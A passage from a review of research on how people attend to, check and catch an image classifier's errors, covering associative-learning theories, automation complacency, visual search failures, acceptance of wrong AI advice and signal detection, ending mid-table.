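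Suppose instead that a software update causes the classifier to mislabel every image in a class it used to get right 95% of the time. The first error produces a surprise of 0.95. If the clinician's expectation moves a fifth of the way towards each new outcome, surprise falls to 0.31 by the sixth error and 0.10 by the eleventh. Attention would move to that class and then away again as the clinician came to expect the errors.

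If predictiveness guides attention, people should attend more to a class of images the classifier always gets wrong than to one it only sometimes gets wrong. But they should attend just as much to a class it always gets right, because its labels are equally predictive. *Reward Draws the Eye, Uncertainty Holds the Eye* describes the same pattern for reward cues. Mackintosh's theory predicts more attention to cues with a 0% or 100% chance of reward than to cues with a 50% chance, and Pearce and Hall's theory predicts the opposite.

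Neither rule gives people a lasting reason to prefer images with only wrong labels over images with only right ones, but the importance of errors could. Le Pelley, Mitchell and colleagues (2016) conclude in their review, *Attention and associative learning in humans*, that people attend most to features that predict valuable outcomes. If catching an error matters more to a clinician than confirming a right label, features that signal errors should draw more of the clinician's attention.

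### Predictive features attract attention

Le Pelley and colleagues drew on 143 articles and found much stronger support in humans for the idea that attention goes to predictive cues than for the idea that it goes to uncertain ones. In one of the standard experiments they describe, participants learned which of two allergic reactions "Mr X" had after eating certain foods. Some foods, such as apples, always led to the same reaction, while others, such as bananas, led to both equally often. Participants then learned about "Mr Y", who ate the same foods but had different reactions. Apples and bananas now predicted his reactions equally well, yet participants learned more about the apples. In an eye-tracking version, participants also looked longer at the previously predictive foods.

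A spatial cueing experiment is closer to a temporal-order judgement. Participants sorted pairs, each made up of a green square and some slanted lines, into two categories. For some participants only the shade of green indicated the category, and for others only the slant did. Later, a square and a set of lines appeared on opposite sides of the screen for 150 ms, and participants pressed a key when a triangle replaced one of them. They responded faster when the triangle replaced the item that had indicated the category, although that item was no longer informative.

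The advantage was clear when the triangle appeared 350 ms after the pair and significantly weaker after 1,000 ms. Le Pelley and colleagues take this as a sign of rapid, automatic attention that people can correct if they have time. The flicker in the experiment with labels may have come too late to reveal such an effect.

People can also direct this kind of attention deliberately. In another experiment in the review, experimenters told some participants after the first phase that the previously useful cues were unlikely to matter from then on. Those participants then looked more at the previously useless cues and learned more about them. In later studies, participants given such instructions still showed some preference for the old predictive cues, though perhaps only because some of them ignored the instructions. A warning that a classifier makes more errors on images of dense breasts might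 therefore redirect a clinician's attention, but these experiments did not test warnings about a machine.

Knowing which kinds of image a classifier gets wrong may not be enough to shift attention to them. In *The Role of Prediction in Learned Predictiveness*, Eatherington and Haselgrove (2022) showed people a target together with one item that reliably accompanied it and another that did not. Across three experiments, participants learned these relationships well, but they developed a tendency to look at the reliable item only under certain conditions. Similarly, a clinician may be able to say that the classifier fails on dense breasts without looking at them any more than before.

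Attention may also shift to a property that every image has, such as density. In a 1966 experiment in the same review, children learned that either colour or shape indicated where a winning chip was hidden. The experimenter then introduced new colours and shapes, and made colour the useful property for all the children. Those who had already learned to use colour found the new solution faster, even though they had never seen these colours in the task. A clinician who has learned that density matters might likewise check the density of every image. Dense images would then get no more attention than others, even though the clinician had learned to look for density within each image.

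### Uncertainty keeps people looking

The evidence that uncertainty affects attention comes largely from eye movements. In *Uncertainty and predictiveness determine attention to cues during human associative learning*, Beesley, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) gave participants pairs of cues, one useful and one useless. Lagator, Muñiz-Diez and colleagues explain in *Mechanisms Underlying the Accuracy of Stimulus Representations* that the useful cue always led to the same outcome in some pairs. In others, it led to its usual outcome on only 70% of trials, for a mean surprise of 0.42. Participants looked longer at the uncertain pairs.

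However, when the cues later led to new outcomes, participants learned no faster about the uncertain cues, and if anything more slowly. One possible reason, mentioned by Chao and colleagues, is that uncertainty may raise attention to everything on display rather than to particular cues. If erratic labels had this effect, people would look longer at both images in a pair, or process both faster, but the attentional weight w would stay at 0.5.

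Chao and colleagues did find that people learned faster about uncertain cues, which led to each of two outcomes half the time, when the task had only four kinds of uncertain trial. With eight, people learned faster about the predictive cues, as in the earlier results. Chao and colleagues suggest that people explore uncertain cues when a task is simple and use reliable ones when it is complex. A classifier's unpredictable errors might therefore draw attention to the kind of image it gets wrong if there is only one such kind, but not if there are many. This is a guess, because the cues in these experiments were not images with labels.

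Lagator and colleagues tested whether uncertainty also improves people's memory for what they see. Pairs of useful stimuli predicted the same outcome every time for one group and 80% of the time for another. Both groups were better at remembering which useful stimuli had appeared together than which useless ones had, but uncertainty made no difference. The extra looking time that other studies found may therefore have little benefit.

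Uncertainty may matter most when it is new. *The onset of uncertainty facilitates the learning of new associations* (Easdale, Le Pelley and Beesley, 2019) reports that the onset of uncertainty increases attention to cues and helps people learn new things about them. This fits the software update example, in which surprise is high at first and then fades.

### Does learning need someone to point out mistakes?

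Outside the laboratory, people often don't find out whether a label was right. Both rules depend on a difference between what a person expected and what happened, so it matters whether attention can change when nobody reveals the correct answer.

The inverse base-rate effect is relevant to this question. In a typical experiment, people learn that patients with a common disease have symptoms A and B, and patients with a rare disease have A and C. The common disease occurs three times as often. When people later see a patient with B and C, they tend to choose the rare disease, although the common one is more probable.

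The leading explanation is based on the learner's own mistakes. People learn the common disease first, so when they see A and C, they wrongly expect that disease because of A. To avoid repeating the mistake, they shift attention from A to C. By the end, C draws more of their attention than B, so they base their answer in the ambiguous case on C.

In *Errorless Irrationality*, Dome and Wills (2026) removed the opportunity to make such mistakes. In their first experiment, people read sentences that gave a patient's symptoms and disease together, without making predictions or receiving feedback. The 125 people in the analysis chose the rare disease for B and C 67% of the time on average (95% HDI [62%, 72%]). In the second experiment, people memorised arrangements of three black shapes and later completed partial ones. The 86 people in the analysis chose the shape from the rare arrangement 73%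 of the time [67%, 79%] in the ambiguous case.

The effect therefore doesn't require anyone to correct the learner. "Errorless" here means only that the correction does not come from outside, and Dome and Wills do not claim that people learn without any error signal. Their computer model produces a copy of each complete pattern and learns by adjusting its attention to reduce the mismatch between the copy and the pattern. The results also apply only to people who learned the patterns well. Dome and Wills excluded about half of those who memorised shapes because they scored below 75% on the training patterns.

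Suppose a clinician sees many images of fatty tissue that the classifier labels correctly and fewer images of dense tissue that it labels incorrectly. If the effect carries over, the clinician would suspect errors in images with both kinds of tissue more often than the base rates justify. This might happen even if nobody told them which labels were wrong, provided they could recognise the errors themselves.

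People's judgements can be biased without their attention being biased, though. Dome and Wills measured choices, but they describe an earlier study that tracked eye movements. During training, people looked longer at C than at A, and this difference was larger than the one between B and A. But when B and C appeared together in the test, people looked at both about equally, even though their choices were biased. If the same happened with a classifier, people could be more suspicious of dense breasts while w stayed at 0.5. However, brain recordings from other studies show stronger responses to C than to B when each appears alone in the test, so the difference in attention may persist after training.

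### A test with systematic errors

Peters and colleagues propose an experiment in which the classifier makes errors on only one subtype of form. Participants would have time to discover this pattern before researchers measured their attention to that subtype. The proposal doesn't specify the details, but a fairly simple version could use the existing forms.

The critical forms would all be blue, since people can tell the two blue types apart by the curve alone. In the learning phase, participants would see one labelled form at a time and judge whether the label is right. The classifier would always label one blue type correctly. It would mislabel the other blue type every time for one group of participants and half the time for another. Correctly labelled red forms would appear among the blue ones so that every participant sees both letters as labels.

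In the test phase, two blue forms, one of each type, would appear and flicker. The labels would appear only after participants had reported which form flickered first. At the moment of the flicker, nobody could know whether the current label was wrong, and no letter on the screen could draw attention to a matching form. Any change in w would have to come from what participants had learned about the two types. The explanations predict different values of w for the type with errors:

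| What guides attention | w if this type is always mislabelled | w if it is mislabelled half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Predictiveness | 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| Surprise | 0.5, perhaps higher at first | Above 0.5 |
| Importance of errors | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5, but closer to it |

The experiment needs both types of image. If it included only the type with half its labels wrong, a w above 0.5 could come from surprise or from the importance of errors. If it included only the type with all its labels wrong, a w of 0.5 would fit both classic rules.

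Using only blue forms in the test removes the difference in colour that complicated the earlier results and keeps difficulty about equal. To control for any preference for one shape, half the participants in each group would see the errors on Type A and half on Type B. Measuring w before the learning phase as well would show how far each person's attention had moved.

Peters and colleagues wanted to change how important a feature is to participants without changing how it looks, but their categorisation rules did not allow this. Swapping the types also solves this problem, because the same convex curve would signal errors for some participants and correct labels for others.

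If w rose when the flicker came after 350 ms but not after one second, the shift would probably be automatic and brief. An eye tracker could also record whether participants looked longer at the curves of both forms, which would indicate that they had learned to attend to the property that matters rather than to one type.

The learning phase need not be long. Participants in the experiments by Dome and Wills saw at most 40 sentences or 120 arrangements of shapes. But many did not learn the shapes well, so researchers would have to check that participants had noticed the pattern, perhaps by occasionally showing a form without a label and asking whether the classifier would get it right. If participants answered correctly and w still stayed at 0.5, ignorance of the pattern would not explain the result.

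In his dissertation, Peters suggests two extensions. One is to increase the errors gradually, as in his earlier experiments, where the share of correct advice fell from 90% to 45%. If surprise guides attention, errors that start suddenly should shift w more than errors that increase gradually, at least for the first few errors. The other is to warn participants during the task, using some warnings that help them identify the pattern and some that don't. A shift in w after a helpful warning but before any errors would show that people can redirect attention without first seeing the classifier fail.

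After the learning phase, researchers could also tell half the participants that the fault has been repaired. If w immediately returned to 0.5 in this group, the shift was probably a deliberate strategy. If w stayed above 0.5 even though participants believed the repair had worked, the shift had become a habit, and people might keep favouring images that no longer needed extra scrutiny.

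## Do people watch an automated system more closely after it fails?

People usually check an automated system more thoroughly after seeing it fail, and in one experiment the effect of a single failure lasted the full two hours. While a system works reliably, people with other tasks tend to check it less. Most of this evidence comes from simulated control rooms and cockpits, so it applies only indirectly to people who look at a classifier's labels. It also concerns attention to the system as a whole, which can change without shifting towards the items the system gets wrong.

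### Checking less when all goes well

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because it has worked well so far. In the classic demonstration, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which participants had to catch themselves. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

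When people had other tasks to do while monitoring an automated routine, after about 20 minutes they were substantially worse at detecting its failures if its reliability was constant than if it kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and reliability made no difference. Complacency therefore seems to depend on competing work. A clinician who reads one mammogram at a time without interruption may be less prone to it than one who is also answering the phone.

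The experiment compared constant reliability with changing reliability, so it doesn't show that people watch a system more closely simply because it makes more errors. People may also get used to a steady rate of errors.

Later work extends the finding to other people and tasks. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that experts and novices both become complacent, and that simple practice does not correct this. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes a related difficulty, the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who supervise a system instead of operating it may struggle to understand what has gone wrong when it fails.

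In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, 22 people made repeated drives with a partly automated system that worked reliably, and their trust rose a little before levelling off. When the system failed at the end of the last drive, 19 of them intervened only after passing a speed limit sign, when they were already speeding. Two hit an obstacle. The study had no comparison group that had already seen the system fail, so it is unclear how much of this delay came from the system's earlier reliability.

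### When is it reasonable to check less?

A person who checks a reliable system less often may be using their time well. Missing a failure does not prove complacency, because anyone with other work has to look away sometimes, and the system may fail then. To call someone complacent, researchers need to know how often that person should have checked. Their standard is optimal sampling, the pattern of checks that best balances the effort of checking against the harm from missed failures.

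A simple model shows how this works. Suppose a person checks a system every T seconds, and each check costs c seconds of other work. Failures occur at random, λ times per second on average, and each second that a failure goes unnoticed costs as much as k seconds of lost work. A failure goes unnoticed for T / 2 seconds on average, so

cost per second = c / T + λ × k × T / 2

Frequent checks make the first term large and rare checks make the second term large. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

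best T = √(2c / (λ × k))

If a check takes 2 seconds, k is 1 and the system fails every 10 minutes, the person should check about every 49 seconds. If it fails every 40 minutes, they should check about every 98 seconds. So when a system fails a quarter as often, the person should check it half as often, and cutting checks to a quarter would be too much.

The same formula applies after a failure. Someone who knows that the system fails about every 40 minutes has no reason to check more often after one more failure, unless that failure is evidence that the system is less reliable than they thought.

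*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied a different cost function to existing data from a flight simulation. In its model, the best way to divide attention did not depend on how reliable the automation was. This can happen if the best rate of checking depends on how fast the instruments change. Under a classic rule, for example, a person needs to look at a dial at least twice per cycle of its fastest movement.

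The paper argues that complacency does not explain why people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently by the model's standard. Complacency should increase as good experience accumulates, but these people became more efficient over time. This is a fair challenge to the classic interpretation, though the conclusion depends on the costs that researchers put into the model.

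Checking a classifier's reading of a medical image is usually worthwhile even when errors are rare, because a missed error can do far more harm than the time lost to a check. Suppose a second look takes 30 seconds and a missed error does as much harm as 100 hours of lost work. If the second look always reveals the error, it is worth taking whenever the chance of an error is above 1 in 12,000.

### One failure, two hours of checking

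Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) measured checking directly in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. In their second experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Whenever a fault occurred, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis. The students could verify it by clicking on instruments to see their readings for ten seconds, so the computer recorded what each student checked. If a student accepted a wrong diagnosis, a warning light stayed red after the repair.

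The diagnostic aid misdiagnosed the first fault for half the students and diagnosed it correctly for the rest. It then gave either 5 correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours, and at the end of the session it failed for everyone.

In the two-hour sessions, students who had seen the early failure checked 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen it. This gap did not narrow significantly during the sessions. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in the time they spent on verification.

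Trust, by contrast, fell sharply after the early failure and then slowly recovered as the aid correctly diagnosed one fault after another, though it never reached the level of the other group. One explanation is that people base their trust on a system's recent performance but check it because they know it can fail. Twenty correct diagnoses are good evidence that the aid is reliable, but they do not show that it cannot fail. Checking may also have become a habit.

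When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 9 of the 44 students who had not seen it fail earlier followed it, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. This suggests that seeing an early failure protected students, but only 11 students made the mistake. Longer experience with a working aid did not make students significantly more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and 3 of 22 after twenty, whereas the number should have risen if complacency had kept growing.

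The number of readings people check can overstate how much attention they are paying. Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. In an earlier experiment in the same article, students who noticed that a diagnosis was wrong spent longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right, while those who missed the error spent no longer than usual.

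### Does it matter how the system failed?

Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with much the same task, published by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in 2008. People who had experienced failures during training checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but 21% of all participants still followed a wrong diagnosis. According to the 2010 review, training cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's advice replace one's own examination of the evidence. That is compatible with these experiments, in which seeing failures reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

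Closer checking may be limited to the part of the system that failed. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people with an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced faults that set off no alarm, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the missed alarms later monitored the alarm function more carefully and overlooked fewer faults, but they did not check the diagnoses any more thoroughly and followed wrong ones just as readily.

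With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect on the diagnoses. Still, the result suggests that a failure doesn't always make people wary of the whole machine. A clinician who has seen a classifier miss a tumour might search unmarked images more carefully without becoming more sceptical of the label "cancerous". This differs from learning which kinds of image the classifier gets wrong, because alarms and diagnoses are separate functions that people can easily tell apart.

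### Errors met early and errors met late

An early error gives people more time to benefit from being careful, but a late one is fresher in their minds when they report how much they trust the system. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine working as military operators or social media moderators. Each person saw 14 images with labels from a supposed AI classifier. Depending on the group, the classifier mislabeled the first image, the last image, one at a random point, or none. In every error, it flagged something harmless as dangerous.

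Participants rated their trust after the last image. Freel and colleagues found that the timing and severity of the error affected these ratings, and that the order of the outputs mattered especially in the lower-stakes setting. They warn that designers could influence trust by arranging for a session to end well. But the experiment had 16 versions, with only about 23 people in each.

A late error may look more damaging than an early one only because trust has had no time to recover. Suppose trust moves a fifth of the way towards each new outcome. If the error is on the first image and 13 correct labels follow, 0.8^13, or about 5%, of the initial loss remains at the end, compared with all of it if the error is on the last image. Trust fell and recovered in a similar way among the students who supervised the life-support system, but their checking did not fade with time. A trust rating at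 the end of a session may therefore be a poor guide to how carefully people are checking.

The order of errors seems to matter less when people have to inspect everything. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 713 participants in total. In the first, people saw 40 blurred photographs in which a supposed classifier had drawn a box to mark a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. For one group, the boxes were right 40% of the time in the first half and 80% in the second. Another group saw the reverse, and for a third the boxes were right 60% of the time throughout.

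The order had a small effect on how much people's answers agreed with the classifier's, but none on how accurate and trustworthy they thought it was. In the second experiment, the change came between two sessions, and participants believed the developers had updated the classifier in between. Here the order had no effect on agreement. People may have treated the updated classifier as a new system, so its past errors no longer seemed relevant.

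Pesenti and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by Nourani and colleagues, in which people who saw correct outputs first relied on the system too much and made more mistakes, while those who saw errors first underestimated the system. One difference is that Nourani's participants chose which items to inspect. If early experience affects how much people check, the effect should be easier to see when they are free to skip items.

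### Reliability and signals from the brain

Brain recordings come closer to measuring attention than checks and ratings do. In the first experiment by Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese, people searched a display for a target line. They either reported its orientation themselves or checked an answer from the supposed AI, which they could overrule. The N2pc, a brain signal that grows with attention to an item on one side of the display, was largest when people worked alone, smaller when the AI was unreliable, and smallest when it was highly reliable.

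People apparently paid less attention to the target when they could leave some of the work to the AI. When the AI was unreliable, their attention rose closer to its normal level, but not above it. So some of the extra attention people give an unreliable system may be attention they would have given the task anyway.

The second experiment measured the contralateral delay activity (CDA), which reflects the difference between what people remember from the two sides of a display. When working with the AI, people had to memorise one side while the AI was responsible for the other. The CDA was generally smaller than when they worked alone, although it should have been as large if they had left the other side entirely to the AI. It shrank further when the AI was unreliable. Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese conclude that people kept track of both sides and monitored the AI's side more when they distrusted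 it.

A smaller difference could also mean that people remembered less from their own side, because remembering the AI's items might have made them forget some of their own. Comparing how well people remembered each side would show whether this happened.

The May 2026 conference abstract gives no sample sizes or statistics, so the size and certainty of these effects are unknown. Because the comparison is between systems, it doesn't show whether people paid more attention immediately after each mistake or settled on a level of attention for the whole session.

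### Where people look when a machine advises them

Eye tracking can show whether a machine's output changes where people look in more realistic tasks. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes presented as an AI's findings. The boxes marked 80% of the lesions and were absent from 80% of the healthy images, and the experimenters told the radiologists these rates.

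On images where the box was correct, the radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer than without a box. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on each image and covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. All three read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so some of the extra time may have come from seeing the images for the first time. But this wouldn't explain why they looked at the lesions sooner with boxes.

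In a mammography study that Matsumoto and colleagues describe, AI support also made readers look longer at lesions but cover less of the breast. A machine's output can thus redirect gaze even when it is correct, and this effect has to be separated from any reaction to errors. Matsumoto and colleagues analysed gaze only for correctly marked lesions and gave their own readers no feedback, so their results do not show how radiologists look at images after discovering a mistake.

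*Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* addresses this question more directly. The researchers recorded where people looked while they worked with an industrial robot. The robot's display used eyes or arrows to indicate the arm's next target. In the block after a wrong cue, people in the first of two studies looked at the display about 16 times per six trials when it showed eyes and about 13 times when it showed arrows. When the display was black, they looked at it about 3 times. The pattern was similar in the second study.

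People therefore did not start ignoring the display after it had misled them. But these figures compare different displays after the error, so they do not show whether people looked more or less than before. People have to look at a cue both to rely on it and to check it against the arm's movement. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whether people looked back and forth between the display and the arm, and how this changed after the error.

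### More attention to the system, an even split between images

Peters and colleagues found that people split their attention evenly between correctly and wrongly labelled forms, which is consistent with the evidence that people watch unreliable systems more closely. Someone who becomes warier of a classifier may examine all of its labels more carefully, which could raise their total capacity without giving either form a larger share.

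The experiment was unlikely to reveal greater wariness in any other way. It mixed trials with right and wrong labels, so any lasting increase in attention would have affected both, and it had no error-free period for comparison. Half the labels were wrong from the start, so participants had no chance to become complacent.

The experiments also differed in where the machine's work appeared. In the memory experiment by Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese, the AI had its own side of the display, so people who monitored it more had to give that side more of their attention. In the experiment by Peters and colleagues, one letter labelled both forms, so watching the supposed AI more closely gave participants no reason to favour either form.

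A temporal-order task could test this with two mock-up classifiers, one right 95% of the time and the other 60%. Each would label one of the two forms, and a coloured frame would show which classifier labels which form. As in the proposed test with systematic errors, the labels would appear only after participants had judged the flicker. Half the participants would see the less reliable classifier paired with one frame colour, and half with the other.

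If people watch an unreliable classifier more closely, w should rise above 0.5 for the forms it is about to label. If its errors make people warier of everything on the screen, w should stay at 0.5 and capacity should be higher than in a control group where both classifiers are right 95% of the time. Researchers could then make the two classifiers equally reliable and continue for another hour to see whether w returns to 0.5 as trust recovers or stays where it was, as checking did in the life-support simulation.

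## Does more attention mean more errors caught?

More attention helps people catch a classifier's errors only if they also recognise what is wrong and act on it. People can look straight at an error and miss it, or accept a wrong label they knew enough to reject. The most direct evidence is about whether people act on errors. It comes from experiments in which people received advice from a mock-up classifier, but these did not measure attention. The evidence that people can look at an error without noticing it comes from outside classifier research, from work on visual search and a study of edited photographs.

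The three steps multiply:

chance of catching an error = chance of attending to it × chance of recognising it once attended × chance of acting once recognised

Suppose a clinician attends to 90% of a classifier's errors, recognises 60% of those and acts on 80% of the ones they recognise. They would then catch 43% of all the errors. Attending to every error would raise this to only 48%, while recognising 90% of the errors they attend to would raise it to 65%.

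### Looking without noticing

A "looked but failed to see" error occurs when someone's eyes land on an object but the person does not report it. In an experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe, some expert radiologists searching scans for lung nodules looked at an inserted picture of a gorilla without reporting it. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe point out in *Errors in visual search* that people also miss clearly visible things they are looking for. Even in a simple search for a letter T among Ls, people routinely miss 5% to 10% of the targets. Perhaps 70% of the lesions that radiologists miss on mammograms are visible enough to attract their attention.

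A second look should help if people miss targets at random, but not if they miss the same ones every time. To test this, Li and colleagues had people search 300 displays of letters twice each, in random order. Someone who misses 10% of the targets each time should miss 1% of them twice if the misses are random, and 10% if the same targets are missed both times. When the letters were white on plain grey, the 19 people in the analysis missed targets almost entirely at random. When the letters varied in brightness on a noisy background, meant to resemble the texture of a mammogram, people missed some targets repeatedly, especially faint ones.

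The researchers then tried to reduce these errors by guiding people's attention around the display. Guidance based on the locations of the letters reduced the repeated misses, but guidance that ignored what was on the display had no effect. Getting people to look around more thoroughly may therefore achieve little unless it directs them to the relevant locations.

### Edited photographs

Deng (2026, *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*) measured looking and recognising separately. In an online experiment, 59 people judged whether AI had edited each of 60 photographs, while a webcam recorded roughly where they looked. Some photographs were unedited. In the others, an image generator had replaced one object with something plausible or implausible, and the edit covered either 5–10% or 25–40% of the picture. For example, in a photograph of a dog and a bed, either the dog became a cat or a toaster,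 or the bed became a leather ottoman or a surfboard.

Participants looked at the edited area in 1,381 of 1,704 edited pictures (81%). The analysis of response times, which used only correct judgements, covered 841 edited pictures. Even if participants looked at the edit in all 841, they failed to recognise at least 540 (39%) of the edits they looked at. If they had looked at every edit, and recognised the additional ones no more often than the rest, their accuracy on edited pictures would have risen from 49% to at most 61%.

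Different properties of the edits mattered for gaze and for judgement. People spent about 16% of their viewing time on small edits and 60% on large ones, although small edits attracted more gaze relative to their area. The new object's plausibility had no significant effect on gaze relative to area, but the odds of a correct judgement were about twice as high when the object was implausible. Size had a much weaker effect on judgements, which was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

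The figure of 39% may be too high, because a webcam measures gaze imprecisely. About 12% of the recorded gaze positions fell outside the picture, so some looks at small edits were probably recorded as landing beside them. And people can hardly avoid looking at some part of an edit that fills a third of the picture. The difference between plausible and implausible edits is harder to explain this way, since the pairs matched in size.

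Deng's participants judged pictures rather than labels. A wrong label is probably more like the cat than the toaster, because nothing in the image looks out of place.

### When the software marks nothing

Computer-aided detection software marks places in a medical image that might contain disease. A mark on healthy tissue draws the radiologist to the place that needs checking, but a lesion the software overlooks has no mark, so the radiologist has to find it without the software's help.

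In the mammography study that Matsumoto and colleagues describe, readers with AI support looked at less of the breast. A lesion that the software missed could easily be in the part they skipped.

Li and colleagues describe two further tendencies that could make unmarked lesions harder to find. After people find one target, they are more likely to miss a second, so a correct mark on one lesion might make a radiologist less likely to find an unmarked one. People also miss rare targets more often, because they give up sooner and become less willing to say that a target is present. In breast screening, only three or four cases in a thousand involve cancer. If software marked 80% of those cancers, fewer than one case in a thousand would contain an unmarked one, and better software would make unmarked cancers even rarer.

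These conclusions are inferences from where radiologists look and from laboratory search experiments. Measuring the harm directly requires comparing how often radiologists miss the same unmarked lesions with and without the software.

### Accepting labels they could have rejected

People also accept wrong labels on images they could have judged correctly. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked 169 psychology students to diagnose a fictitious disease by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. About half the students also saw a label from a supposed AI, which was right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the ten with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

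Students without labels misjudged an average of 0.69 of those ten samples, so the task was well within their abilities, but students with labels misjudged 2.21. The students with labels had probably stopped examining the samples closely, although some may have seen that a label was wrong and deferred to it anyway. Those who made more of these errors also thought the AI had been more accurate (r = 0.56), which would be odd if they had noticed its mistakes.

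In a second experiment, people who had worked with the labels went on to make the same errors after the labels were gone. Repeated errors on one kind of image therefore do not always make people suspicious of that kind, and some people learn the error instead.

People can also recognize an error only partly. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants gave incorrect recommendations lower trust ratings than correct ones before being told which were which. They had apparently noticed something about the errors, but a person can trust a recommendation less than usual and still follow it.

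### Advice that got worse and then recovered

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) measured how people's decisions change when a mock-up classifier gives advice of varying quality. They ran four experiments with 131 people in total. In two, participants sorted geometric forms into Type A and Type B, and in the other two they separated real photographs from AI-generated pictures. Each task had a laboratory and an online version.

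Participants first judged 216 images on their own. One to ten days later, they judged the same images again with the supposed AI's advice. The advice had a 90% chance of being correct in the first third of the session. This fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45% in the middle third, then returned to 90% in the last third.

Participants accepted 86% of the correct advice and 45% of the wrong advice. Advice counted as accepted whenever a participant's answer matched it, so these figures may include answers they would have given anyway. Peters and Scharlau therefore also counted how often participants switched to the advice after first giving a different answer, which was 74% of the time when the advice was correct and 35% when it was wrong.

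(One table in the article has the "yes" and "no" columns for switching the wrong way round, which would make the figures 26% and 65%. These cannot be right. Participants would have kept their own answer against correct advice 5,627 times, but they rejected correct advice only 3,266 times in all. Another table, which splits the same decisions by instruction, has the columns in the right order.)

Participants gave the same wrong answer as the advice 2,595 times. In 1,325 of these cases, they had been right on their own and switched to the wrong answer. In the other 1,270, about half of the total, they had already made the same mistake without advice, so there is little sign that they could have recognised that the advice was wrong.

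Even so, the advice helped overall. It was correct on 79.7% of trials, and participants' accuracy rose from 66.5% alone to 79.3% with it. Some of this gain may come from practice, because no group repeated the task without advice. Following every piece of advice would have produced about the same accuracy, even though participants rejected more than half of the wrong advice. They also rejected some of the correct advice, which was four times as common as wrong advice, and these mistakes cancelled out the gain.

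Participants also seem to have noticed that the advice was getting worse. According to the results section, their trust had fallen and their distrust had risen by the end of the bad phase, though not after the first drop to 75%, and neither returned to its earlier level. The abstract says the opposite, that trust rose and distrust fell. The signs in the published regression tables also fit the abstract unless the coding was reversed, and the article does not explain them. The abstract is probably wrong, because Peters reports a fall in trust in his dissertation, and he is quoted saying the same in *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a news item from his research centre, TRR 318.

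If trust did fall, this had little effect on decisions. Participants performed no better in the last third of the session than in the first, although Peters and Scharlau had expected them to learn to spot bad advice from the many errors in between. The researchers never asked participants whether a given piece of advice was wrong, so the data do not show how many errors participants recognised and accepted anyway.

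### Told to be sceptical

Peters and Scharlau also tested whether people do better if they are suspicious from the start. They told about half the participants to use the advice but to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. These participants accepted 44% of the wrong advice and 85% of the correct advice, compared with 46% and 86% for those who had only been told that the AI was good but not perfect. For wrong advice, the data were about 12 times as probable if the instruction made no difference as if it did, although this calculation treats thousands of decisions by the same people as independent.

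One instruction before a long session may be too weak. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that a warning did reduce the influence of a biased AI in a task like Vicente and Matute's. Afterwards, 93% of people who were warned said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who were not. So even without a warning, most people knew that the AI made mistakes, but knowing this is easier than identifying each mistake as it occurs.

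### Suspicion and discernment

Someone who rejects more labels will catch more errors even if they have become no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. Signal detection theory separates a person's willingness to reject labels from their ability to tell which are wrong. It assumes that every label looks wrong to some degree, and that these impressions form two bell curves, one for right labels and one for wrong labels. Wrong labels look more wrong on average, but the curves overlap.

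Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the person cannot tell right from wrong labels at all. The criterion, c, is the point beyond which they reject a label. It is 0 when it lies midway between the curves, and negative when the person is more suspicious and rejects labels on weaker evidence. The two rates follow from

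share of wrong labels rejected = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of right labels rejected = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Suppose a clinician checks 1,000 labels, of which 50 are wrong. With a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a neutral criterion, they reject 84% of the wrong labels (Φ(1)) and 16% of the correct ones (Φ(−1)), so they catch 42 errors and raise 151 false alarms. The table compares this with other values.

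| Clinician | Errors caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 | Rejected labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2, neutral (c = 0) | 42 | 151 | 22% |
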